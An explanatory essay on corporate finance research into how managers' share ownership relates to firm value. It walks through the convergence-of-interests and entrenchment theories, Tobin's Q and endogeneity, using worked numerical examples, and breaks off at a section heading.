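# Managerial share ownership, entrenchment and firm value: why a larger stake may help and then harm

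## The finding and the terms needed to follow it

Managerial ownership, or insider ownership, is the percentage of a company's shares that its officers and directors hold. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, compared 371 of the largest American industrial firms using 1980 data. A firm's market value relative to the cost of its assets rose with the board's combined stake up to about 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose slightly beyond that. Researchers dispute what causes this pattern and how general it is. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001), in *Ownership structure and corporate performance*, argue that ownership itself depends on the firm's circumstances, and studies of other firms and years have found curves of other shapes.

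The usual explanation of the curve involves two opposing effects. The first, which economists call convergence of interests, is that a manager with a larger stake bears more of the cost of wasting company value. The second, entrenchment, is that the manager may also become harder to remove, and so freer to act on private preferences.

### Why managers may not serve the owners

The worry that managers neglect owners is much older than the curve. Its classic statement is Berle and Means's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which describes how ownership had changed in large American companies. A farmer who works his own land has an interest in the enterprise, has power over it and does the work. The nineteenth-century factory owner hired managers to run the business but kept the interest and the power, while the stockholder of a large corporation keeps only the interest.

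Means had collected the evidence a year earlier. At the end of 1929, the largest stockholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of its stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7%, and no director or officer held as much as 0.1%. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, judged that management ultimately controlled 44% of the 200 largest railroads, utilities and industrial companies, and that the companies it controlled had 58% of the group's wealth. He acknowledged that many of his classifications were careful guesses. Scholars still disagree about how well this picture fits American companies, and Cheffins and Bank (2009) discuss the dispute in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*.

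Although all stockholders profit when the company does, it matters who controls it, because the people in control can also profit at its expense. *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of the 1932 book, gives an example. Suppose the people in control own 60% of the stock and sell the company some property at a price that gives them a $1 million profit at the company's expense. Their share of the company's loss is $600,000, so they come out $400,000 ahead, and the other stockholders bear the remaining $400,000 of the loss. More generally, if the company loses exactly what the controllers gain, controllers with a fraction *s* of the shares keep 1 − *s* of every dollar diverted. They keep 40 cents if they own 60% of the shares and 99 cents if they own 1%, while a sole owner gains nothing.

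The law already made such open self-dealing difficult in 1932, but those in control could still steer profitable business to a second company they owned or trade on inside information. Managers may also work against the owners without being greedy. They may do so by reinvesting profits to enlarge their own power, or by treating workers better or building a finer product than the market rewards, out of professional pride, which benefits workers and customers at the stockholders' expense. Other motives do the owners no harm. For example, a manager who wants the prestige of success will pursue profits as long as people measure success by profits.

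### What can discipline a manager

The first check is the board of directors, which stockholders elect and which can dismiss the officers. In a widely held company this check is weaker than it looks, because a small stockholder has little incentive to find out what management is doing, as Burkart and Lee (2007) note in their survey of the theory, *The One Share - One Vote Debate*. Someone with $5,000 of stock who spends a week on the accounts and raises the company's value by 1% earns $50. At election time, such a person can ignore the vote, attend the meeting and cast a negligible number of votes, or sign a proxy, a form that hands the votes to a committee picked by the existing management. Means concluded that where ownership is sufficiently scattered, managers can virtually choose their own successors.

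Opponents can also collect proxies, and the resulting contest is called a proxy fight. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the votes in the Standard Oil Company of Indiana, set out to remove its chairman, Colonel Stewart. The board backed Stewart, who also appealed to the 16,000 employees who owned stock, and during the campaign the company declared a 50% stock dividend. Rockefeller won with 59% of all outstanding votes. He needed eminent lawyers, an expensive mailing to stockholders and the Rockefeller name to do it, and Means wondered whether anyone with less money and prestige could have won with a similar stake. Incumbents can also charge their campaign expenses to the company, which gives them a further advantage.

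In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys enough shares to outvote the incumbents and replaces them without their consent, so there is no need to persuade other voters. Bad management makes a takeover more attractive because it lowers the share price and leaves more room for improvement. But scattered ownership can block a takeover too. Suppose the shares trade at $10 and a bidder who could make them worth $15 offers $12. A holder of 100 shares does better to refuse, because her refusal will not decide the outcome, and if the bid succeeds without her, her shares will be worth $15. If everybody reasons this way, the bid fails, although all of them would have gained by selling at $12. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

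The market for managers and competition in the product market also put pressure on managers, and neither depends on how stockholders vote. A manager with a record of poor results will struggle to find the next job, and a company that wastes money loses ground to rivals with lower costs. Morck and colleagues list these two forces, together with takeovers, as ones that may push even a manager with a tiny stake towards raising the firm's value. Takeovers, board elections and proxy fights depend on stockholders' votes, and a manager who owns a lot of stock is one of the voters.

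### One share, two rights

An ordinary share carries cash-flow rights, which entitle its holder to a slice of the company's profits and value, and voting rights, which let the holder vote on electing directors and approving a sale of the company. A manager who buys 20% of a company gets 20% of both. The cash-flow rights give the manager a reason to make the company more valuable. The votes help the manager defeat attempts to bring in someone thought to be better at the job.

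Cash-flow rights give a manager an incentive, while votes give extra protection. An ordinary share combines the two in fixed proportion, so the size of a manager's stake does not by itself show which effect is larger. Morck and colleagues held that theory could not settle the matter, so they said their study was as much a description of data as a test of a hypothesis.

Burkart and Lee set out the standard, respectable case for keeping the rights together, which is that shareholders are paid last, after lenders and employees, so they have the strongest interest in the firm's value, and each should have a say in proportion to the money at risk. Companies have often departed from this rule, most simply by issuing dual-class shares, two kinds of stock with unequal votes. In 1925 the car maker Dodge Brothers sold common stock, four-fifths of which had no vote for directors. Means estimated that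 the investment bank Dillon, Read could control the $130 million company with voting shares worth less than $2.25 million. The New York Stock Exchange stopped listing non-voting stock in 1926, but dropped its one-share-one-vote requirement in 1986 under pressure from rival exchanges. When Burkart and Lee wrote their survey, about 10% of listed American firms had dual-class shares.

### Tobin's Q

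To test whether ownership affects firm value, researchers need a measure of value that works across industries. Most of the studies use Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. A firm with shares worth $700 million and debt worth $300 million has a market value of $1 billion. If its plant and inventories would cost $800 million to replace, its Q is 1,000/800, or 1.25. Investors value this firm at a quarter more than the cost of replacing its physical assets.

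The extra quarter may come from good management, but it could equally come from a patent, a well-known brand, a monopoly or good growth prospects. A drug company with one lucrative patent can have a high Q under mediocre managers. Morck and colleagues themselves called Q a "very noisy signal" of management performance. They used it because they wanted to know how ownership structure relates to a firm's value, and Q is at least based on what investors will pay.

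The economist James Tobin intended the ratio for a different purpose. *The Misuse of Tobin's Q* (Bartlett and Partnoy, 2018) recounts that macroeconomists used it to study investment, reasoning that a firm with a Q above 1 should keep investing until Q falls to 1. A high Q can therefore be a sign of worthwhile projects that nobody has undertaken. This is a particular problem for studies of entrenchment because, as Warachka points out in *Tobin's Q Does Not Measure Performance*, entrenched managers may prefer a quiet life and invest too little, which lowers the firm's net present value while raising its Q. If a firm's assets cost $100 million and its market value is $200 million, its Q is 2. Suppose a new factory would cost $50 million and add $75 million to the market value. Building it would make the owners $25 million richer but lower Q to 275/150, or about 1.83.

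The denominator of Q, replacement cost, is hard to estimate, so later studies mostly substitute book value, the depreciated figure at which accountants carry the assets. Both measures leave out much of what a firm has spent on research or on its brand. Suppose two firms each spend $100 million and reach a market value of $120 million. If one spent all the money on machines and the other put half of it into research, their Qs would be 1.2 and 2.4, though both did equally well with what they spent. If this error were unrelated to ownership, it would only make the results less precise. But if insiders tend to hold large stakes in young technology firms, whose most valuable assets never reach the books, researchers will credit the stakes with value that came from the research. Bartlett and Partnoy argue that the errors in the book-value version can bias results, and in the journal version of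 their article, *The Misuse of Tobin's q* (2020), they name share ownership among the subjects that scholars have studied with this faulty measure.

The obvious alternative to Q is the accounting profit rate, which measures what managers have achieved rather than what investors expect of them. Both measures are imperfect, because accounting conventions distort profit rates and investors' moods distort Q. Demsetz and Villalonga do not choose between them but complain that researchers have favoured Q without much argument. In their sample of 223 firms, the two measures had a correlation of about 0.60, so they overlap, but the choice between them can still matter. A pattern that appears in both deserves more trust than one that appears only in Q.

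### Regression and endogeneity

The 1988 finding comes from a cross-sectional regression. "Cross-sectional" means that the data are a snapshot, with many firms at one date. Picture a chart with one dot per firm, managerial ownership along the bottom and Q up the side. A regression finds the line that passes closest to the dots, in the sense that the squared vertical gaps between dots and line add up to the smallest possible total. Researchers normally add control variables, such as the firm's size, debt, research spending and industry, so as to compare like with like. For firm *i* the equation is

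Q*ᵢ* = *a* + *b* × ownership*ᵢ* + *c* × controls*ᵢ* + *e*ᵢ

where *e* stands for everything about the firm that the other terms leave out. The slope *b* is the difference in Q that goes with one more percentage point of ownership, among firms with the same values of the controls. Since one straight line cannot rise and then fall, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny used a piecewise linear regression, which allows the slope to change at chosen levels of ownership.

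The slope *b* measures how much raising the managers' stake by one point would change Q, provided that *e* is unrelated to ownership. When the two are related, economists call ownership endogenous, and *b* no longer measures that effect.

The people in a town who saw a doctor most often last year will on average be in worse health than the rest. A regression of health on appointments would therefore give a negative slope, but this wouldn't show that doctors make people ill. Part of the correlation comes from reverse causation, because illness sends people to the doctor, and part comes from a common cause, because old age brings both more illness and more check-ups.

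A link between ownership and firm value may reflect reverse causation or a common cause. Managers who expect good news have a reason to buy or keep their company's stock, so value, or the expectation of it, can drive ownership. A young firm with a brilliant product may also have both a high Q and a founder who has not yet sold many shares, without either causing the other. Control variables help only with common causes that somebody has measured, and choosing them takes judgement. If insiders happen to hold larger stakes in fast-growing firms, researchers ought to control for growth. But if good management under a large stake produced the growth, controlling for it removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

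A cleaner test would follow firms whose ownership changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Morck and colleagues considered that approach but compared firms at a single point in time instead, because large changes in ownership are rare outside fights for control of a company, and much else happens during those fights.

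## How a larger stake brings a manager's interests closer to shareholders'

The controllers in Berle and Means's example took their gains in money, so with any stake short of full ownership they profited from each dollar they took. But a manager cannot turn a grand office into cash, and she enjoys each further improvement to it less than the one before. Eventually, an improvement is worth less to her than her share of what it costs. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) used this idea to work out how a manager's behaviour changes with the fraction of the firm she owns.

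### The manager's share of each dollar

A manager who owns the whole firm will spend some of its money on things she likes, such as thick carpets, charitable donations, a bigger computer than the firm needs or supplies from her friends' companies. Part of this spending may pay for itself, so Jensen and Meckling count only the net cost, *F*, which is the value the firm loses when this spending exceeds the most profitable level. The sole owner stops when one more dollar of *F* is worth exactly a dollar to her. She bears the whole cost, so nobody else loses.

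Now suppose she sells some of the shares and keeps a fraction *a*. Another dollar of *F* still costs the firm a dollar, but her own shares lose only *a* of it. With 95% of the stock, she goes on spending until the last dollar is worth only 95 cents to her. With 5%, she would let the firm pay a dollar for something she values at six cents. If *b*(*F*) is what the benefits are worth to her in dollars, she makes

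*b*(*F*) − *aF*

as large as possible, and so she stops where the marginal benefit of *F* equals *a*.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the stake can matter. Let the benefit be *k* ln *F*, with *k* = $1 million and *F* in millions of dollars. The marginal benefit is then *k*/*F*, and setting it equal to *a* gives *F* = *k*/*a*.

| Manager's stake | Cost to the firm (*F*) | Part that other shareholders bear | Saving from one more percentage point |
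|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $99 million | $50 million |
| 5% | $20 million | $19 million | $3.3 million |
| 25% | $4 million | $3 million | $0.15 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $1 million | $0.04 million |
| 100% | $1 million | none | none |

In this example, most of the savings come while the manager's stake is still small. Raising the stake from 1% to 100% saves the firm $99 million. The increase from 1% to 5% accounts for $80 million of that, and the increase from 25% to 100% for only $3 million.

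That result depends on how quickly the manager's benefit from extra spending falls. Suppose instead that the first dollar of spending is worth a full dollar to the manager, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $100 million. The cost to the firm is then $99 million at a 1% stake, $95 million at 5%, $75 million at 25% and $50 million at 50%, so each percentage point of ownership saves $1 million. Jensen and Meckling were fairly confident about which way their cost curves sloped, but much less confident about how the curves bent, which they thought only evidence could settle. They also expected shareholders and lenders to watch the manager more closely as outsiders supplied more of the money, which would reduce the large costs in the top row of the table. Most of the savings come from the first few percentage points of ownership if the manager's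 pleasure in extra spending fades quickly and outsiders do little to restrain her.

Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict between managers and shareholders was probably over effort, rather than perks such as carpets and computers. A manager with a small stake has less reason to search for profitable new ventures or learn a new technology. Suppose a venture would bring worry and lost weekends that she considers as bad as losing $1 million. If she owns 5% of the firm, she will pursue the venture only if it adds more than $20 million to the firm's value. If she owns 25%, she will pursue it for anything above $4 million. Shareholders would never see most of the ventures she passed up, so this loss is harder to police than an extravagant office.

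### Who bears the cost

A founder who sells shares still bears the cost of her later behaviour if the buyers anticipate it. Suppose a firm would be worth $500 million if the manager took no private benefits, and the value she gets from them is again logarithmic. As sole owner she takes $1 million of benefits, and the firm is worth $499 million. If she sells 75% of it, she will take $4 million, and the firm will be worth $496 million. Buyers who expect this will pay 75% of $496 million, or $372 million. Her remaining quarter is worth $124 million, so her total wealth is $496 million, and she bears the whole $3 million fall in value. The extra benefits are worth about $1.4 million to her, so she is roughly $1.6 million worse off.

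She therefore has a reason to let others restrain her. If she can agree at the time of the sale to audits or limits on her budget, buyers will pay more for the shares. These restraints also cost money, so the two sides will add them only as long as each one saves more than it costs. Jensen and Meckling defined "agency costs" as the sum of what outsiders spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on guaranteeing her conduct, and the remaining loss of value. They argued that selling shares can still be worthwhile despite these costs. The founder may need the $372 million for a project she could not otherwise afford, or she may not want all her money in one company.

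### What a larger stake costs

In its simplest form, the theory implies that a manager will put all her wealth into the firm before taking any outside money, because outside money brings agency costs. Jensen and Meckling recognised that owner-managers generally do not do this, and attributed it to risk. Someone who spreads her wealth over many companies can offset a bad year at one with a good year at another. They cite a finding that dividing money equally among 40 randomly chosen New York stocks removes about 55% of the risk of holding a single average one. They also cite a survey in which the median chief executive's holding in his own company was worth $1.3 million at the end of 1972 and $557,000 a year later.

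A manager who dislikes risk will want to be compensated for bearing it. If the shareholders pay her with $10 million of stock that she may not sell, and she values it at only $7 million in cash, they have spent $3 million on her incentives. The cost per share rises as more of her wealth goes into the firm, while in the logarithmic example the benefit per share falls. She and the shareholders should stop well short of full ownership, at the point where the cost of the extra risk from another share equals the saving in agency costs.

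One would then expect managers to own less of riskier firms. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999), in *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership*, tested this on a random sample of 600 American firms from 1982 to 1992, with ownership figures for about 70% of them. They measured risk as the part of each share price's daily volatility that did not come from movements in the whole market. Managers did hold smaller percentages of the more volatile firms, although the pattern came from firms outside the Fortune 500. The result may understate how much risk discourages ownership. Demsetz and Lehn had earlier suggested that managers of volatile firms have more room to misbehave, which would be a reason to give them larger stakes.

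In a very large company, a large percentage stake is too expensive to be practical. Raising a manager's stake in a $10 billion firm from 5% to 25% would mean giving her another $2 billion of stock, or finding a manager rich enough to buy it. In the worked example, that increase would save the firm $16 million.

### Percentages and dollars

A 1% stake is worth $1 million in a $100 million firm and $100 million in a $10 billion firm, so the two managers probably don't have the same incentives in every respect. Baker and Hall (2004), in *CEO Incentives and Firm Size*, compared the smallest tenth of the firms in their sample with the largest tenth. In the largest firms, a chief executive's wealth changed about a tenth as much for each dollar of change in the firm's value (for an ordinary shareholding, this is the percentage owned), but the dollar value of the executive's stake was about ten times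 higher. The heads of large firms therefore seem to have much weaker incentives than those of small firms on the first measure, but much stronger ones on the second.

Baker and Hall argue that the right measure depends on what the manager is deciding. For example, one manager might own 10% of a $100 million firm and another 1% of a $10 billion firm, which roughly matches the proportions they found.

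- A corporate jet that wastes $5 million wastes the same amount in either firm. It costs the first manager $500,000 and the second only $50,000, so the percentage stake is the right measure, and the large firm has the worse problem.
- A reorganisation that raises a firm's value by 2% adds $2 million to the small firm and $200 million to the large one. The first manager gains $200,000 and the second $2 million. Here the right measure is the dollar value of the stake.

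Many decisions fall between a jet and a reorganisation. Suppose a manager's effect on a firm is proportional to *V*^γ, where *V* is the firm's value. If *a* is her percentage stake, her incentive is then proportional to *aV*^γ, which is the percentage stake when γ is 0 and the dollar stake when γ is 1. Baker and Hall call γ the elasticity of the chief executive's productivity with respect to firm size, and their answer depends on it. They estimate that this productivity rises significantly with size, and that incentives overall are roughly constant across firms or slightly weaker in large ones. For the two invented managers, incentives would be equal at γ = ½, since the large firm is 100 times bigger and its manager's percentage stake is ten times smaller.

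Neither measure accounts for how rich the manager already is. Himmelberg and colleagues point out that theorists generally emphasise the stake relative to the manager's wealth, because $10 million of stock means more to someone with $12 million than to a billionaire. Himmelberg and colleagues could not observe managers' wealth, so they used the value of the shares per manager instead.

Dollar incentives can also change greatly while the percentage stays the same. Hall and Liebman (1997), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, report that measures of how strongly American chief executives' pay responded to performance rose by factors of 2 to nearly 7 between 1980 and 1994. Part of the increase came from more valuable shareholdings, and part from larger awards of stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Ownership figures often leave out some of these options,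 though this may not matter much when comparing managers. Himmelberg and colleagues cite data for 1992 to 1996 in which incentives calculated from stock alone correlated above 0.95 with incentives calculated from stock and options together.

Tobin's Q measures value relative to the size of the firm, so the same dollar gain raises it less in a larger firm. The $16 million saved in the worked example by raising the stake from 5% to 25% would raise Q by 0.16 in a firm whose assets cost $100 million to replace. In a firm with $10 billion of assets, it would raise Q by 0.0016, which is too little for a regression to detect. So if convergence of interests explains the rise in Q that Morck and colleagues found among the largest industrial firms, the managers' private benefits must grow with the firm, as the cost of neglected ventures or unprofitable expansion does. For decisions whose effects grow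 this way, Baker and Hall recommend measuring the stake in dollars, but Morck and colleagues' 1988 study used percentages. Controlling for firm size reduces this problem, because the two measures rank managers in the same order among firms of equal value, but doesn't remove it in a sample that mixes small and large firms. Himmelberg and colleagues found that managers and directors held 32% of the shares on average in roughly the smallest third of firms, and about 10% in the largest third.

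### A curve that never turns down

In this theory, firm value always rises with the manager's stake. A manager with a higher *a* pays more for each dollar of private benefits. As long as she values each further dollar less than the last, she will take fewer of them, and whatever she does not take stays in the firm. Changing the benefit function can alter how steeply firm value rises at different points, but cannot make it fall. McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional evidence on equity ownership and corporate value*, also read the theory as predicting that firm value rises with the share insiders own. The drop in Q between 5% and 25% in the 1988 data must therefore have another cause.

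A fall in firm value at high levels of managerial ownership doesn't prove entrenchment, because the cause could be managers' reluctance to risk their own money. Suppose a project has an even chance of adding $60 million to a firm's value or taking $40 million off it. Shareholders with small holdings in many companies would want the firm to go ahead, because the average result is a gain of $10 million. A manager who owns half the shares stands to gain $30 million or lose $20 million, and she may well refuse. If enough managers with large stakes turn down projects like this, firm value could fall as ownership rises.

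The more familiar explanation concerns outside shareholders' power to dismiss the manager, which Jensen and Meckling ruled out by assumption. In their model, outside shares carry no votes, so the manager is as secure with 1% of the stock as with 99%. They acknowledged that if outside shares carried votes, a manager would worry about letting her stake fall far enough for the other shareholders to fire her. They left the value of the right to hire and fire the manager to a later paper.

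## How a larger stake protects a manager from removal

Once outside shares carry votes, a manager's own shares protect her from removal because nobody else can vote them. If she holds enough, she can run the company badly for as long as she is willing to bear her part of the cost. Morck and colleagues credit two articles in the June 1983 issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics* with pointing out this drawback of large managerial stakes.

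### The owner nobody can dismiss

Demsetz (1983), in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, rejects the common assumption among economists that a firm comes closest to maximum profit when its owner runs it. An owner who spends most of his waking hours at work will want to enjoy himself there. Suppose he likes the company of people who share his religion, and accepts a lower profit to hire them over more productive workers. If he later stays at home and leaves the management to someone with the same tastes, he no longer enjoys that company and would rather have the money. He will look for managers who don't discriminate, or cut the pay of those who do by more than the profit he used to give up. Separating ownership from management can therefore reduce this kind of indulgence. Demsetz accepts that scattered owners find it harder to watch their managers, which tends to increase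 it.

Demsetz's real example is the elder Henry Ford. He says Ford grew stubborn in his later years and enjoyed dominating the people around him, even though it reduced his own profits. Ford's lieutenants watched the company decline and could do nothing. According to Demsetz, Ford kept his position only because he owned the company, and he doubts that Ford would have lasted as long at a publicly held corporation.

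Ford had about as strong a financial incentive as a manager can have, but it didn't change his behaviour. He was largely spending his own money, and Demsetz sees nothing inefficient in an owner knowingly giving up profit for something he values more. Outside shareholders, however, pay for the manager's pleasures without sharing them.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain what usually protects outside investors. They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results and setting the rewards. In a large corporation, officers propose and carry out the important decisions, while others, with the board at the top, approve and check them. Where the same few people do all four, outside investors have little protection. Small firms often deal with this by restricting share ownership to the decision makers and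 to relatives and business associates who have other ways of keeping them in line. The owners then cannot spread their risk, and the firm has to choose its managers partly for their wealth.

A manager with a dominant stake in a listed company fits neither arrangement. Her votes give her influence over the people who are supposed to approve and check her decisions, yet outsiders still own much of the stock. Morck and colleagues took Fama and Jensen's argument to imply that companies in which management owns a majority of the shares should have trouble surviving, and only 14 of the 371 firms they studied fit that description. But they acknowledge that the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules, which require dispersed ownership, might explain the shortage equally well.

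### Weston's observation

Under the entrenchment hypothesis, as Morck and colleagues state it, a manager who controls a substantial fraction of the shares may have enough votes, or enough influence more generally, to be sure of keeping her job at an attractive salary. She can then act on her own preferences, though probably less freely than a manager with the same control and no shares, because she bears part of the cost through her shares.

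Evidence that a large stake protects managers from removal comes from Weston, who reported in 1979 that no firm in which insiders owned more than 30% had ever been taken over by a hostile bidder. Weston estimated that the level of insider ownership above which a hostile bid could not succeed was between 20% and 30%.

A 30% stake can be enough to protect a manager, even though control takes half the votes. If the insiders hold 30% and vote together, a challenger needs 50 of the remaining 70 points, or 71% of everyone else's votes. Rockefeller won 59% of all the votes at Standard Oil of Indiana. If the chairman there had held 30%, Rockefeller would have needed 84% of the remaining votes to reach that total.

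Weston's observation does not establish that these firms were unable to remove their managers. A manager who owns 30% of a company could make a lot of money by accepting a good offer. Morck and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Walkling and Long, which found that officers were less likely to resist a bid when they stood to gain more money from it. Some firms with large insider stakes may therefore have been sold with the insiders' agreement, and Weston's count of hostile takeovers would not include them.

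### Stulz's takeover model

Stulz (1988), in *Managerial control of voting rights*, shows how votes alone could make a firm's value rise and then fall as the manager's stake grows. Morck and colleagues describe a manager who values control and refuses to sell her shares to a bidder. If she holds a fraction *a* of the company, a bidder who needs half the votes has to get them all from the other holders, who own 1 − *a*. The fraction of the outside shares that the bidder must win is

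0.5 / (1 − *a*)

which is 50% when the manager owns nothing, 67% when she owns 25%, and 100% when she owns half.

Winning a larger fraction of the outside shares costs more. Real shareholders differ in the price they will accept, unlike the free-riding shareholders described earlier, who all held out for $15. Some would owe more tax if they sold, and some think better of the company. A bidder who needs only half the outside shares can ignore the more reluctant holders, but one who needs every share has to satisfy them all. So the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeds the market price, rises with the manager's stake. In McConnell and Servaes's account of the model, the chance that a hostile bid succeeds also falls as the stake rises, reaching zero when the manager owns 50%.

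Before any bid arrives, the share price already reflects the premium that shareholders may one day receive, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. To see how this product can rise and then fall, suppose that winning a fraction *x* of the outside shares takes a premium of $10 × *x*² per share, so that the last holders are much harder to persuade than the first. Suppose also that the most a bidder would pay is equally likely to be any amount between nothing and $10. (Both assumptions are invented for this example and are not Stulz's.)

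| Manager's stake | Outside shares the bidder needs | Premium per share | Chance of a successful bid | Expected premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $2.50 | 75% | $1.88 |
| 10% | 56% | $3.09 | 69% | $2.13 |
| 25% | 67% | $4.44 | 56% | $2.47 |
| 40% | 83% | $6.94 | 31% | $2.12 |
| 50% | 100% | $10.00 | 0% | none |

The expected premium is highest at a stake of about 29%, but the rise before that point depends on the formula assumed for the premium. If the premium were $10 × *x* instead, the expected premium would fall steadily as the stake grew, from $2.50 at a stake of zero to $2.22 at 25% and on to nothing at 50%. Morck and colleagues accordingly say only that management's refusal to sell "sometimes" raises the firm's value. The fall to nothing at 50% depends much less on the formula, because at that stake no bidder can succeed without the manager.

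The manager in this model does her job no better with 25% of the shares than with none. Shareholders gain because her refusal to sell forces the bidder to pay more. Morck and colleagues contrast this with Jensen and Meckling's model, in which shareholders gain because the manager wastes less. A rise in Tobin's Q at low levels of ownership is consistent with both explanations. Accounting profits could help separate them, since less waste should raise a firm's profits, while the prospect of a takeover premium raises only its share price.

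The bargaining explanation has some direct support. Stulz, Walkling and Song (1990), in *The Distribution of Target Ownership and the Division of Gains in Successful Takeovers*, found that when several bidders competed for a company, its shareholders gained more if its managers owned more of it. They do not report this relationship for their sample as a whole. Because they studied only successful offers, they could not measure how many bids a large managerial stake deterred, and deterrence is the part of the model that harms shareholders.

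The two theories also disagree about large stakes. In Stulz's model, firm value is lowest when managers own 50%, and the takeover mechanism gives no reason for it to rise again. Morck and colleagues argue that a board with 25% to 30% of the votes may already be free to reject any challenge. Further shares then add little protection but still strengthen managers' incentive to raise firm value, so value can rise again.

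### Entrenchment without many votes

Voting power does not easily explain why value should start to fall at a stake as low as 5%. If a manager holds 5%, a bidder needs 52.6% of the outside shares instead of 50%, and if the manager holds 10%, the bidder still needs only 56%. Morck and colleagues thought that a stake of 5% to 10% was probably too small to win a proxy contest or elect directors unaided.

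Morck, Shleifer and Vishny suggest that managers with larger stakes also tend to have other advantages that make them hard to remove. A manager may have founded the company, worked there for decades or filled the board with her subordinates, or she may be good at persuading shareholders. They cite a 1985 study by Johnson and co-authors of chief executives who died suddenly. Share prices rose on the news when the dead executive was a founder, but not otherwise. Investors apparently thought that these companies would be worth more without their founders, or at least that somebody could now buy them. In a separate study, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that companies run by the founding family were much less likely than average to be taken over by a hostile bidder.

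This makes the entrenchment hypothesis more believable but harder to test. A founder with 3% may be impossible to remove, while a hired manager with 15% may be easy to dismiss if there is a large outside shareholder or an active group of outside directors. If ownership is only a rough sign of entrenchment, there is no theoretical reason to expect the decline in firm value to start at any particular percentage. And if founders are entrenched by their status as founders, giving a hired manager more shares may not entrench her as much.

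### Power to refuse and willingness to go

A manager's stake affects both whether she can block her own replacement and whether she wants to. In an invented example that combines the two, replacing her with a better available manager would add $100 million to the firm's value, but her office is worth $30 million to her. That $30 million is a private benefit of control, which *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (1988) defines as something that management or an acquirer gets and the company's other security holders do not.

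Suppose replacing a manager would raise the firm's value by $100 million but cost her $30 million personally. If she owns a fraction *a* of the shares, she gains *a* × $100 million by leaving, so she agrees to go only if she owns at least 30%. Below that she resists. Assume that her chance of blocking the change, through her votes and the influence that comes with them, rises linearly from zero at 5% ownership to 100% at 25%. While she owns less than 30%, the expected loss from keeping her is $100 million multiplied by that chance.

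The table adds the everyday waste from the earlier logarithmic example, assuming she spent the firm's money that way before the successor became available.

| Manager's stake | Willing to go? | Chance she can block | Expected loss from keeping her | Earlier waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 0% | none | $100 million | $100 million |
| 5% | No | 0% | none | $20 million | $20 million |
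| 10% | No | 25% | $25 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| 20% | No | 75% | $75 million | $5 million | $80 million |
| 25% | No | 100% | $100 million | $4 million | $104 million |
| 30% | Yes | 100% | none | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 50% | Yes | 100% | none | $2 million | $2 million |

The firm's value rises up to a stake of 5%, falls until 25%, and recovers at 30%. A manager with 5% cannot prevent her removal, while one with 30% leaves willingly because she would rather have the money. She does the most damage in between, when she has enough votes to stay but too few shares to make leaving worthwhile. The turning points at 5% and 25% are assumptions chosen to match the 1988 estimates, so the table is not evidence for them. The sudden recovery at 30% is also artificial. A manager who valued her office at $20 million would leave at 20%, and one who valued it at $60 million would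 stay until her stake reached 60%, so the recovery would be gradual in a sample of many firms.

The losses in the middle of the table also arise only if the other shareholders cannot pay her to leave. With 20% of the shares, she would gain $20 million on them by leaving, $10 million less than she would need to agree. The other shareholders would gain $80 million from her departure and could easily make up the difference. Morck and colleagues raise this possibility, but think shareholders' ability to bribe managers is probably severely limited. They also point out that a low market value doesn't by itself prove there is a problem. If the office were worth $120 million to her, she would refuse to leave even as sole owner, and nobody would be worse off. A founder selling part of her company may likewise accept a lower price for the shares in order to keep control.

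### A manager who is wrong about her successor

So far the manager has known that her successor would do better. Suppose instead that she wrongly believes he would destroy $50 million of value. Leaving now seems to cost her the $30 million that her office is worth to her, plus her share of the $50 million. She expects to lose $32.5 million if she owns 5% of the firm, $42.5 million if she owns 25%, and $55 million if she owns half. She will therefore fight harder to stay if she owns more of the firm.

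Her power to block is the same as before, so the expected loss still climbs to $100 million at a stake of 25%. But it stays there at every higher stake, because no number of shares will make her want to leave. The recovery disappears, and removing her private benefits would not restore it, since a manager who got nothing from her office would still resist to protect her investment. In general, she consents only if *a* times the value she thinks her successor would add is at least $30 million. If she merely underestimates him, and expects him to add $50 million rather than $100 million, she will leave once she owns 60%.

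Paying her to leave also becomes harder. When she owns half the firm, she wants $55 million to go, but the other shareholders would gain only $50 million from her departure, so they cannot agree on a price. With these numbers, a deal is impossible once her stake passes about 47%.

It can be hard to tell whether a manager is indulging himself or is simply mistaken. Demsetz treats Ford's behaviour as a taste for dominance, but a man who sincerely believed that he knew best might have behaved in much the same way. Morck and colleagues come close to describing entrenchment through error when they discuss directors who are not top officers. These directors get few perks, yet their shareholdings showed a similar pattern to those of the officers. Morck and colleagues suggest that such directors may use their freedom to fund projects that they think desirable but investors do not.

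A manager who resists a successor may be right. If he would destroy $50 million, blocking him saves the shareholders that amount, and a large stake gives her good reason to judge the question carefully. But she is judging her own replacement, and nobody can overrule her. In a sample of firms, some managers with large stakes would presumably judge correctly and others would not. If one in four of those with 40% stakes made the mistake described here, the average expected loss at that level would be $25 million, and firm value would recover only partly.

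## The studies of 1988 to 1991 that found the curve

Convergence of interests and entrenchment can combine into curves of many shapes. Between 1988 and 1991, three teams of economists published estimates of the curve for American firms. Each team related Tobin's Q to the stake that insiders held and found that a straight line fit the relation badly. They disagreed about where the curve bends and, over some ranges, about whether it rises or falls.

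### The boards of 371 large firms

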